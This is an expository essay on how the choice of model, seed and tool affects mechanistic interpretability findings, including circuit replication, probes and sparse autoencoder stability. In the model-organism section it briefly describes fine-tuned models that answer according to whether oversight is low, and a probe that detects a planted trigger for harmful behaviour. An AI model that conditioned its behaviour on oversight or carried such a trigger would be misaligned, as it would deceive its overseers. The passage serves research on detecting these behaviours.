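# How the choice of model affects interpretability results

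## The models researchers study and the methods they use

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Developers choose how a network learns, but they do not write the computation it ends up with. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs fit the data, and researchers must then work out what those parameters do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, a branch that examines parameters and internal activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes on a given input) to explain behaviour.

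Interpretability researchers always study a particular network. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) calls this a model instance and defines it by its architecture, initial parameters and training data. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is one example. Many general claims about how language models work began as measurements on one or two model instances, and measurements on others might have been different.

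### From text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A tokenizer, a fixed rule for cutting up text, splits a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It may split a rare name such as "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". GPT-2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while that of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 152,000, so the same sentence can become a different sequence of tokens in each.

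The model looks up a vector for each token, 768 numbers long in GPT-2 small. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If $h^{l}$ is the vector after layer $l$, then

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $a^{l}$ comes from the layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ from its MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron. Since everything adds up, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of single components. This is a large part of why transformers lend themselves to this kind of analysis.

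Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector at each position up to and including it. How well the query matches each key determines the weight on that position. The weights sum to one, and the head adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. A head at the final "to" that puts most of its weight on "Mary" brings information about that name to the position where the model makes its prediction. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a non-linear function and shrinks it again. Researchers have often traced the recall of facts to the MLP.

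After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Here "Mary" should have the highest probability.

Attention heads in different layers can also work together. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a passage that mentions Mr Dursley and later reaches "Mr D". An early head has already recorded at the position of "urs" that the previous token was "D". A later head, called the induction head, uses this information to find "urs" and makes it more likely to be predicted next.

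### What the methods produce

To find the components behind a behaviour, researchers interfere with them. Ablation switches a component off, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to an average. Activation patching swaps in the activation that the component had on an altered prompt, say one with different names. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}}))$$

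where $f$ is the model, $\tilde{h}$ the replacement activation and $M$ a measure of success, such as the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". The product is a circuit: a set of components, with the links between them, that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped the circuit for the Mary-and-John task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. Circuits are usually partial accounts; Barez and colleagues put the typical share of behavioural variance that a circuit explains at 60–80%.

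A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a model's activations. It yields an accuracy score and, if the probe is linear, a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but doesn't show that the model uses it. A powerful probe can also learn arbitrary labels, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels and report how much more accurate the first one is.

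Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no list of properties in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation $h$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction, $z$ holds the strength of each feature, and the second term pushes most strengths to zero. Out comes a dictionary of thousands or millions of directions, which people or other models then label by looking at the texts that activate each one. The rewriting loses something. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment in which SAE reconstructions cut GPT-2 small's performance by 10% when the SAE had trained on task-specific text, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text.

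Researchers use steering vectors to change a model's activations rather than read them. A common way to make a steering vector is to average the activations on prompts that show a trait and subtract the average on prompts that lack it. Adding this vector to the activations while the model runs should produce more of the trait. The method yields the vector and a measured change in behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction that makes a chat model refuse requests more or less often, though it may be only one of several ways the model represents refusal.

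All of these products are specific to the network they came from. Head 9 of layer 9 in one model has no particular connection to the head with the same number in another, and a direction of 768 numbers does not fit a model with a wider residual stream. Researchers therefore usually build probes and steering vectors for one model at a time. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) notes this practice before testing ways around it.

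### Four kinds of subject

| Subject | Access to the inside | Compute | Training data | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained from scratch for research | Full, often with checkpoints from during training | Low; a laptop can be enough | Known | Good for popular suites, none for a new design |
| General open-weight model | Full, but often only the finished model | From one graphics card to a cluster | Often undisclosed | The widest choice |
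| Model fine-tuned to have a planted behaviour | Full | Moderate, since the base model already exists | Known for the planted part | Those of the base model, if they still fit |
| Production model | The developer's staff; outsiders mostly see text | Very high | Rarely disclosed | Mostly the developer's own |

A model can be both built for research and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. One example is Pythia, a suite that the non-profit EleutherAI trained. It comes with public training data, saved checkpoints and, for some sizes, repeat runs under different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training). Trott used a 2022 Mac laptop to study nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints, which nobody could do with a production model.

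Researchers can go further and train a network to be easier to interpret. One method that Barez and colleagues describe forces most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, which leaves much smaller circuits to untangle. The resulting models perform worse than ordinary ones of the same size and are far more expensive to train, and the method has trouble beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Findings from small models in general also may not carry over fully to larger ones. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the pair of heads from the Dursley example is enough to produce the copying behaviour. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, so the toy circuit only suggests what to look for in them.

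General open-weight models, such as GPT-2, Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, have abilities that toy models lack. Their developers built them for use and sometimes disclose little about how they were trained. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2's weights but not its training text. The advantage of these models is the tools available for studying them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) highlights TransformerLens, an open-source library that lets researchers store, change or remove activations in models such as the GPT-2 family. Ready-made SAEs exist for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Using them saves researchers the expense of training their own, which is substantial because an SAE typically has more parameters than the layer it describes.

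Nobody knows in advance the correct explanation of an ordinary model's behaviour, which makes it hard to check what an interpretability method finds. Researchers can instead plant a known behaviour by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. They call the result a model organism. For *Pando* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B into 720 variants, each trained to answer yes or no according to a rule they had chosen, such as "yes" if oversight is low and risk is above 70. They kept only variants that passed 95% accuracy, and could then check whether an interpretability method recovered the rule. However, a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training. On a model with a planted trigger for harmful behaviour, a simple linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99%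 on a scale where guessing gives 50%. The researchers behind that result attributed it to how far apart the two sets of activations were.

Production models are the ones people use and the ones safety arguments are usually about. Outsiders can send them text and read the replies, but can rarely see their activations. Insiders can see the activations, but their methods can still miss much of the model's computation. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers at OpenAI inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, a production model at the time, the altered model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

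### A record built on few models

Sharkey and colleagues reviewed the field in January 2025 and found that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability work had covered three broad groups of models: convolutional networks for images, and text models based on BERT or GPT. BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT-type models use only the text to the left.

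*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles, published up to July 2025, on what transformer language models know about syntax. BERT accounts for 30% of the 3,074 results in those articles, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Only 13% of the articles compare models that read in both directions with models that read left to right. Syntax research took off just after BERT appeared, so these shares probably overstate BERT's place in interpretability as a whole, where GPT-type models now get most of the attention. That timing is a weaker explanation for why so many results come from one model family.

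Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers chose BERT because it was available early, performed well and suited many questions. *Pando* uses Gemma 2 2B, citing the speed of experiments on it and the SAEs and circuit-tracing software that already existed for it. Such choices reinforce themselves, since people build tools for the models that others study and then study the models that have tools. Even an attempt to widen the evidence can rely on familiar models and tools. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of how models handle facts and counterfactuals. It kept GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B from that study and added Llama 3.1 8B, running all three through TransformerLens.

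These are sensible practical reasons to study GPT-2 or BERT, but they don't make either model typical of language models. If ten papers agree about GPT-2 small, that is good evidence about that model, but all ten are based on the same trained network, so their findings may not hold for other models.

### Hidden variables

Research on fact recall shows that findings from commonly studied models may not hold in others. Earlier studies of GPT-type models had traced recall to MLPs in the early layers, using tasks such as completing a sentence about where a landmark stands. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models. They added noise to the subject of each sentence so that the model could no longer recall the fact, then restored one component at a time and measured how far the right answer recovered.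 In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, early MLPs accounted for most of the recovery. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention layers had a notably strong effect.

If one paper studied only GPT-2 XL and another only Qwen2.5, their conclusions about where language models store facts would differ, and both could be right about their own model. The two models differ in training data, tokenizer and design, so comparing the papers would not show which of these differences caused the disagreement. Each one is a confounding variable, meaning that it could have caused the result but nobody varied it on its own.

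Choe and colleagues tried to find out why Qwen2.5 relied on attention when GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. They checked whether the cause was Qwen2.5's tokenizer, which split subjects into several tokens, but the pattern held on 100 sentences with single-token subjects. MLP width did not match the pattern, since Llama has wider MLPs than either Qwen2.5 model in the comparison but behaves like GPT-2 XL. The number of heads did not match it either. Nor did attention type or vocabulary size, since Llama shares a type of attention with Qwen2.5 that GPT-2 lacks, and its vocabulary is much closer in size to Qwen2.5's. They did not compare training data.

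The families also do not divide cleanly. In GPT-2 Large, early attention also contributed to recall, and in Llama 3.2 3B, blocking early attention did clear damage. When the researchers cut single layers out of the recovery process in Qwen2.5 1.5B, removing the key attention layer reduced the effect by only 8%, while removing the key MLP layer reduced it by 84%. On that test alone, Qwen2.5 looks much like GPT-2. They argue that information flows around a removed attention layer by other routes, and a harsher test, which blocked the output of five consecutive layers, again pointed to early attention. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the contrast between families depends partly on which intervention one trusts.

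The study's most informative comparison used several Qwen2.5 and Llama models that DeepSeek had further trained to imitate its reasoning model, R1. Most of them kept the recall pattern of the model they started from, although one based on Qwen2.5 7B gave inconsistent results. DeepSeek's training is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two families. The remaining possible causes are all the differences between the original Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and separating them would require models that differ in only one respect.

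## Stating which models a finding is meant to describe

Before choosing a model, a researcher has to decide whether the finding will describe that model alone or a wider group. Trott counts a model retrained with a new seed as a different model instance, even if it behaves the same way. He frames the choice using psychology's distinction between idiographic research, which describes a single case, and nomothetic research, which looks for general laws. An idiographic study of GPT-2 small succeeds if it describes that model accurately. A nomothetic study treats GPT-2 small as a sample, so the researchers also have to name the population it came from.

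All the models that a single training procedure could produce form a population that is fairly easy to define. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT 25 times, varying the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, so that researchers could separate claims about one trained network from claims about the training procedure. The original BERT did worse than all 25 on a question-answering test and better than all 25 at recognising duplicate questions. Small differences in the training set-up may partly explain this, but nobody could have told from the original model alone that its scores were unusual.

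Careful methods do not guarantee that a finding will hold beyond the checkpoint it came from. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes an experiment on a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will change. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and controlled for confounds. They found a large effect in one trained checkpoint, but it disappeared when they tested another.

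### Five ways to share a mechanism

Anyone who makes a claim about several models also has to say what those models have in common. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to their nouns, at heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia 14M. The head numbers would be meaningless in a retrained model, because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change what the model computes. The layer number is still informative, since each layer uses the output of earlier layers.

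Trott proposes five properties that a mechanism could share across models. Applied to induction heads, they give claims like these:

| Shared property | Sample claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Every Pythia model that continues repeated sequences does so with induction heads | A Pythia model that continues them without any such heads |
| Position | Induction heads sit about halfway through the layers | Models in which they sit near the start or the end |
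| Development | They appear after about 2 billion tokens of training | A training run in which they appear far earlier or later |
| Relation | They depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer | Induction heads that keep working after ablation of every previous-token head |
| Configuration | Their weights lie in the same region of weight space | Induction heads whose weights are no more alike across models than those of unrelated heads |

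If a finding is meant to describe a circuit in several models, the circuit should at least serve the same function in each. Trott suggests testing this by ablating the circuit in each model and checking that behaviour changes in similar ways. The test needs a control task, because some components matter for almost every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap even between tasks as unrelated as addition and ARC, a set of science questions. If ablating a group of heads harms two models on the same task, the heads may only be doing general work that both models rely on for many tasks.

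A claim about where something occurs in a model is ambiguous until the researcher chooses between absolute and relative depth. Layer 6 is halfway through a 12-layer model but a quarter of the way through a 24-layer one, and a researcher who chooses after seeing the results can count either kind of match as a success. Claims about development require checkpoints saved during training. Using Pythia checkpoints, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models. Trott found that previous-token heads were more consistent across Pythia seeds in when they appeared than in where.

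Configuration is the least explored, and Trott knew of no work on it for induction heads. The result of comparing models on configuration could also depend on the coordinates a researcher uses. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that the residual streams of separately trained small transformers differed by something close to a random rotation. In raw coordinates, a feature pointed in unrelated directions in two models. After fitting one rotation per pair of models, McCann could move SAE features and steering vectors between them without retraining. A researcher could therefore claim that two such models share a geometry up to rotation, but not that they share a direction.

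Trott thinks induction heads do well on the other four properties, partly because their function is so close to the training objective. Tracking what followed a token last time is an obvious way to predict what comes next. There is less reason to expect a mechanism that researchers define through a human concept, such as a noun phrase, to appear in every model.

### Rewriting the claim about indirect objects

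Indirect object identification (IOI) is a good test of this because, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), it is the most-replicated task in the circuit-discovery literature. Wang and colleagues described a circuit that completes sentences in which, for example, "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once. Duplicate-token heads detect the repeated "John", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer attention away from it, and name mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

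The narrowest version of the claim is that, in GPT-2 small, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head) copy the name, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 steer them away from the repeated one. Supporting this claim doesn't require testing a second model, but the claim has to specify the inputs. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates, and when they added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, in which a circuit found on prompts with the names in one order scored 0.87 on those prompts and 0.54 on prompts with the order reversed. With a different circuit-finding method, the scores were 0.96 and 0.86.

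A claim about specific attention heads must also specify the training checkpoint. Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 in Pythia 160M became a name mover after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, though the model continued to perform the task being studied.

A slightly broader claim is that GPT-2 small's training procedure produces heads of these types. This claim no longer specifies head numbers, and testing it requires retraining the same architecture on the same data with new seeds. Outsiders cannot do this exactly, because OpenAI never published the training text. The nearest substitute may be a set of ten GPT-2 models from the Mistral project, which Sellam and colleagues mention.

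The next claim, that GPT-2 models in general solve IOI in these three steps, needs tests on the medium, large and XL sizes. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested the medium one in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They found every type of head from the original circuit, with different layer and head numbers, such as 15.14 and 18.5 for name movers, but one type behaved differently. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", which work against the right answer by attending to all the names and lowering their scores. In GPT-2 Medium, the corresponding head attends only to the second "John" and lowers its score, which helps, and this head had the largest effect of any. Whether the two models share this type of head depends on whether the definition of the type includes its effect on the task.

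To extend the claim beyond GPT-2, researchers need to test models with other training data, tokenizers and architectures. Tigges and colleagues studied Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each step of the algorithm, they measured the effect of ablating the heads responsible as a fraction of the effect of ablating every component that could have influenced the step. The fraction was generally more than half, and models of every size used name-mover and S-inhibition heads. The smallest model had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads to detect the repetition. All these models share an architecture and a training set, and the researchers acknowledge that one family cannot show whether the result is general. There is also some evidence that the links between heads carry over. *Talking Heads* (2024) identifies an inhibition head in Pythia 160M (6.6) that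 feeds a mover head (9.5), much as in GPT-2.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Same But Different*, made a more informative comparison between GPT-2 small and CPM-distilled, a model with the same architecture trained on Chinese text. CPM-distilled had largely the same circuit, although it chose the right name only 84.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small. They found no negative name movers in it, but they did find a head that took its information directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowered the score of the repeated name. They also found the familiar types of head in BLOOM 560M, a multilingual model. Across these studies, the heads that lower the scores of names vary more than the heads that copy names.

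The broadest version, "language models solve IOI this way", covers every architecture and size, including production models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested it on Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. All three ranked the right name higher on at least 99.6% of prompts, and every word in the prompts was a single token in all three tokenizers. Xu grouped heads by where they attend, ablated each group and compared the damage with that from ablating random heads in the same layers. The group that mattered most differed between the models. Removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia, removing S-inhibition heads lowered it by 32 in OLMo, and removing name movers lowered it by 18 in OLMoE.

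Xu's test is not strong enough to support the conclusion that models of this size have no single circuit for the task. GPT-2 small's circuit also starts with previous-token heads, and removing early heads can do more damage than removing late ones even when the circuit is the same. Other heads may also compensate when late heads are removed. This happened when Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Name movers might therefore not have come first by Xu's criterion in GPT-2 small either. In Pythia 1B, removing the name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, but removing them together with S-inhibition heads made the model prefer the wrong name, so the late heads were contributing there too.

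Caution is also needed because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name only 57% of the time, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%. The set-ups for that model must have differed in some way.

Evidence from a larger model weakly supports Xu's conclusion. In Gemma 3 4B, *Test, then Route* (2026) reports that the strongest mover head recovered only 27% of the effect, and three of the top ten did not copy names at all. The computation in that model seems to be spread over many components. None of this clearly refutes the broadest claim, but that claim has little support either. The evidence does support a narrower claim that in GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters, BLOOM 560M and one Chinese model, attention heads detect the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other.

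### Objections to the framework

Trott answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that interpretability is idiographic, meaning that it studies individual cases, so its findings don't need to generalise. He replies that the field plainly wants general results, and quotes a 2020 essay in which Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of features if circuits turned out to be universal. This is a fair answer to anyone who studies GPT-2 small and makes claims about language models in general. Trott concedes that it doesn't answer someone who only wants to understand one important model.

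Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuit in each new model, leaving little to extrapolate. Trott says that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the circuits differ, and that predicting those differences would be a sign of progress. This defends the theory's value, but a stronger reply is that outsiders cannot run such tools on most production models, so they have to extrapolate or say nothing. Automation also doesn't settle what counts as the same circuit. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva ask whether one can tell that two networks use the same algorithm without fully interpreting either, and any answer needs a definition of "same".

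Trott largely agrees with the view that function settles this by itself. He calls function probably the only strictly necessary property and treats the other four as extra information that can raise confidence in a match. The IOI studies suggest that the harder problem is defining function. A head that lowers the scores of names hurts performance in GPT-2 small and helps it in GPT-2 Medium, and researchers can't tell from timing or position whether that is one function or two. They have to choose a definition and include it in the claim.

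One complaint about Trott's experiment is that it covered only a very simple kind of head in closely related models. He answers that generalisation should at least work in the easiest case, which is reasonable for a demonstration. However, he measured where heads attend and not what they contribute to predictions, so the experiment doesn't test their function.

The most serious objection concerns sampling. Most models come without alternative seeds or checkpoints. Trott adds that, even worse, existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, because companies and research groups built them for their own purposes. He replies that the question is just as important despite the difficulty, that suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2 allow some progress, and that some studies, such as one of position, can do without checkpoints. These points are true, but they do not make the sample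 representative. Trott compares the problem to psychology's reliance on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Psychologists can recruit people elsewhere, but nobody can draw at random from the language models that someone might build. There is also no agreed way to weight models, so it is unclear whether nine seeds of Pythia 14M should count as nine models or one.

His reply therefore works for populations that researchers can sample or list, such as further seeds from one training procedure or every size of Pythia, but not for "language models" in general. One sound counterexample can refute a claim about all language models, but researchers cannot determine what share of them a finding holds for, however many they test.

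## Measuring how much results vary by chance

Retrained copies of one model are the easiest population to sample, and even there an interpretability result can change from copy to copy. Until a researcher knows by how much, a difference between two models means little. Suppose, in an invented example, that someone trains models A and B with three seeds each and counts the attention heads in the circuit for one task. The counts are 4, 5 and 9 for A, and 6, 7 and 8 for B. The means are 6 and 7, so B's circuit looks larger by one head. The sample variances are 7 and 1, which makes the standard error of the difference

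$$\sqrt{\frac{7}{3}+\frac{1}{3}} \approx 1.6$$

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so these counts give no good reason to think that the models differ. A 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −5 to 7 heads. With only one seed of each model, the researcher could not tell how uncertain the difference was, and in three of the nine possible pairings A would appear to have the larger circuit. If the spread stayed the same, reducing the standard error to 0.5 would take 32 seeds of each model.

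The model's seed is only one source of chance. Some methods have seeds of their own: an SAE starts from random parameters, so two SAEs trained on the same network can differ. Results also depend on which inputs the researcher happened to use. If each of $m$ model seeds gets $r$ runs of the method, each on a fresh sample of inputs, the variance of the average result is about

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{method}}+\sigma^2_{\text{inputs}}}{mr}$$

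Extra runs or prompts shrink only the second term. A paper that tests 10,000 prompts on one trained network may describe that network precisely, but it doesn't show how much results vary between networks.

### Retraining the model

*Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether the same model trained from another seed would have it. Pythia is one of the few model families where they can check for a circuit across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes. It reports that training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions.

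Trott's study of previous-token heads used nine seeds at each of four of those sizes. He ran the models on sentences from a collection of English stories and scored each head by the average share of its attention that went to the previous token. At every size, the highest-scoring head began to stand out around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott then correlated the whole curve of scores over training between pairs of models. The correlation averaged 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

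Those correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that stay flat, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The early Pythia checkpoints are also spaced by doublings, so smaller differences in timing would not show up. Still, the rise did not come ten times earlier or later in any of the seeds.

The position of previous-token heads was less consistent across seeds. In Pythia 14M, which has six layers, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. When Trott changed the measure to attention to the previous token divided by attention to the current one, the findings about timing held but those about position changed.

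Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) looked for attention heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well distances between the model's vectors for the word predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. In the main release of Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 attended from the noun to the modifier, and ablating them hurt performance more than ablating other heads in that layer.

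They then repeated part of the analysis on nine other seeds of Pythia 14M. Performance improved sharply at similar points in training, but its final level varied. In every seed, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in roughly half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the ablations, so nobody knows whether the layer 4 heads matter in the other seeds as the layer 3 heads do in the main release.

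This is probably not independent support for Trott's result. Both studies used the same nine networks, and the modifier always came directly before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the main release attended mostly to "of". That head is at least partly a previous-token head, so the two studies may have located many of the same heads.

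Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) test position more directly in *What Survives the Reset*. They trained a 12-layer model with 144 attention heads on English text under three seeds. The seeds changed the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token), the order of the data and the tokenizer, but every run started with identical parameters in the attention heads and MLPs. Head numbers can therefore be compared between these runs, but not between models with unrelated starting points. To find induction heads, they fed in random sequences that repeated once and measured how much each head attended to the token that had followed the current token the first time.

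They also started from "donor" networks that had already trained on something else, and replaced the embeddings and tokenizer before the English training began. The last column below gives the average Jaccard index across pairs of seeds. For each pair, the index is the number of heads that both seeds have divided by the number that at least one has.

| Starting parameters | Induction heads present in all three seeds | Positions used by any seed | Overlap between seeds |
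|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 12 | 0.00 |
| Donor trained on strings of brackets | 0 | 19 | 0.03 |
| Donor trained on part-of-speech tags | 4 | 5 | 0.87 |
| Donor trained on English | 3 | 4 | 0.83 |

With a random start, the seeds averaged four induction heads each and had none in common. Chance would give much the same result, since two sets of four heads picked at random from 144 would share a head only about one time in ten. With an English donor, the heads that all three seeds shared were exactly the ones the donor had formed. The bracket donor had no induction heads to pass on.

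In this model, the exact position of an induction head depended on chance unless an earlier stage of training had already fixed it. Because the seeds changed three things at once, the experiment can't show whether changing only the data order would move the heads. It also compared individual heads rather than layers, so the induction heads may still have formed at similar depths.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, covered far more networks. They trained 26 small GPT-type designs, with 50 seeds of most and five of a copy of GPT-2 small. For each head in one network, they looked for the head in the same layer of another network whose attention pattern was most similar, and averaged that best similarity over all the other seeds:

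$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_h,A^{(n)}_{h'}\big)$$

The bar is an average over prompts, and a score of 1 means every other seed has a head with the same pattern. In an eight-layer model, the average fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Deeper models had a larger dip in the middle layers.

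A score of 0.70 does not mean that 70% of heads recur. Picking the best of eight or sixteen candidates inflates the score, and longer prompts lowered it sharply. The comparison between layers is more reliable than the score. In deeper layers, the unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's output than the stable heads in the same layer, so a circuits researcher who looks for important heads there will tend to pick ones missing from a model trained with another seed.

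Bali and colleagues also found that the training recipe affects how much models trained from different seeds differ. Heads were considerably more stable across seeds when the models were trained with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the parameters, than with plain Adam. An estimate of seed variation from one recipe may therefore be wrong for a model trained with another, even if the two models perform equally well.

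The residual stream varied less across seeds than the heads did, but the rotation McCann found between separately trained models can hide this. He applied SAEs trained on one of nine Pythia 70M seeds to the others. From layer 2 onward, the SAEs reconstructed the activations worse, on average, than guessing the mean activation would have. After he rotated the activations, the same SAEs explained 85–99% of the variance. A measure of seed variation that ignores the rotation will therefore greatly overstate how much the seeds differ.

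### Retraining the tool

A researcher can also hold the network fixed and retrain only the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial parameters. Each feature in an SAE has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Because features come in no particular order, they paired features across SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

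By that rule, two SAEs with about 33,000 features shared 42% of them on an MLP in Pythia 160M. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to short strings inside longer, often foreign words, and their similarity was only 0.10. If a researcher searches one SAE for a concept and doesn't find it, the network may still represent the concept, and an SAE trained with another seed might have a feature for it.

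The share of features that SAEs have in common depends on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell when SAEs had more features or let more of them activate at once, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs trained with the usual sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, a newer type that keeps only the $k$ strongest features on each token. These differences may explain why earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the older type, found more than 90% of features in common.

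Ready-made SAEs can hide the problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it started every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for Gemma 2, from the same seed. Features that seem to recur across layers in that collection may do so partly because of the shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that although features differ between seeds, the ones that change matter less. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features were stable (a close match in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and about 10% were unstable (a match in at most 5%). These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models, SAE sizes and matching rules differ.

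To see what the stable and unstable features contributed, they deleted features of each kind from the SAE's output and put the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features activate less often. Deleting stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. The unstable features were also cruder. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

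Unstable features from different SAEs may also have more in common than one-to-one matching can detect. Two SAEs can learn different features that cover the same part of the activation space, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on a sheet of paper and still describe every point on it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that each SAE's unstable features were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, which was largely the same for every SAE. They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this shows one way instability can arise and that other unstable features may not arise this way.

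I find that a fair answer to the worry that SAE features are mostly noise.

An average over thousands of features can't show whether a particular one is stable, so it is less useful to anyone whose argument depends on a single feature. More training doesn't remove the instability. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

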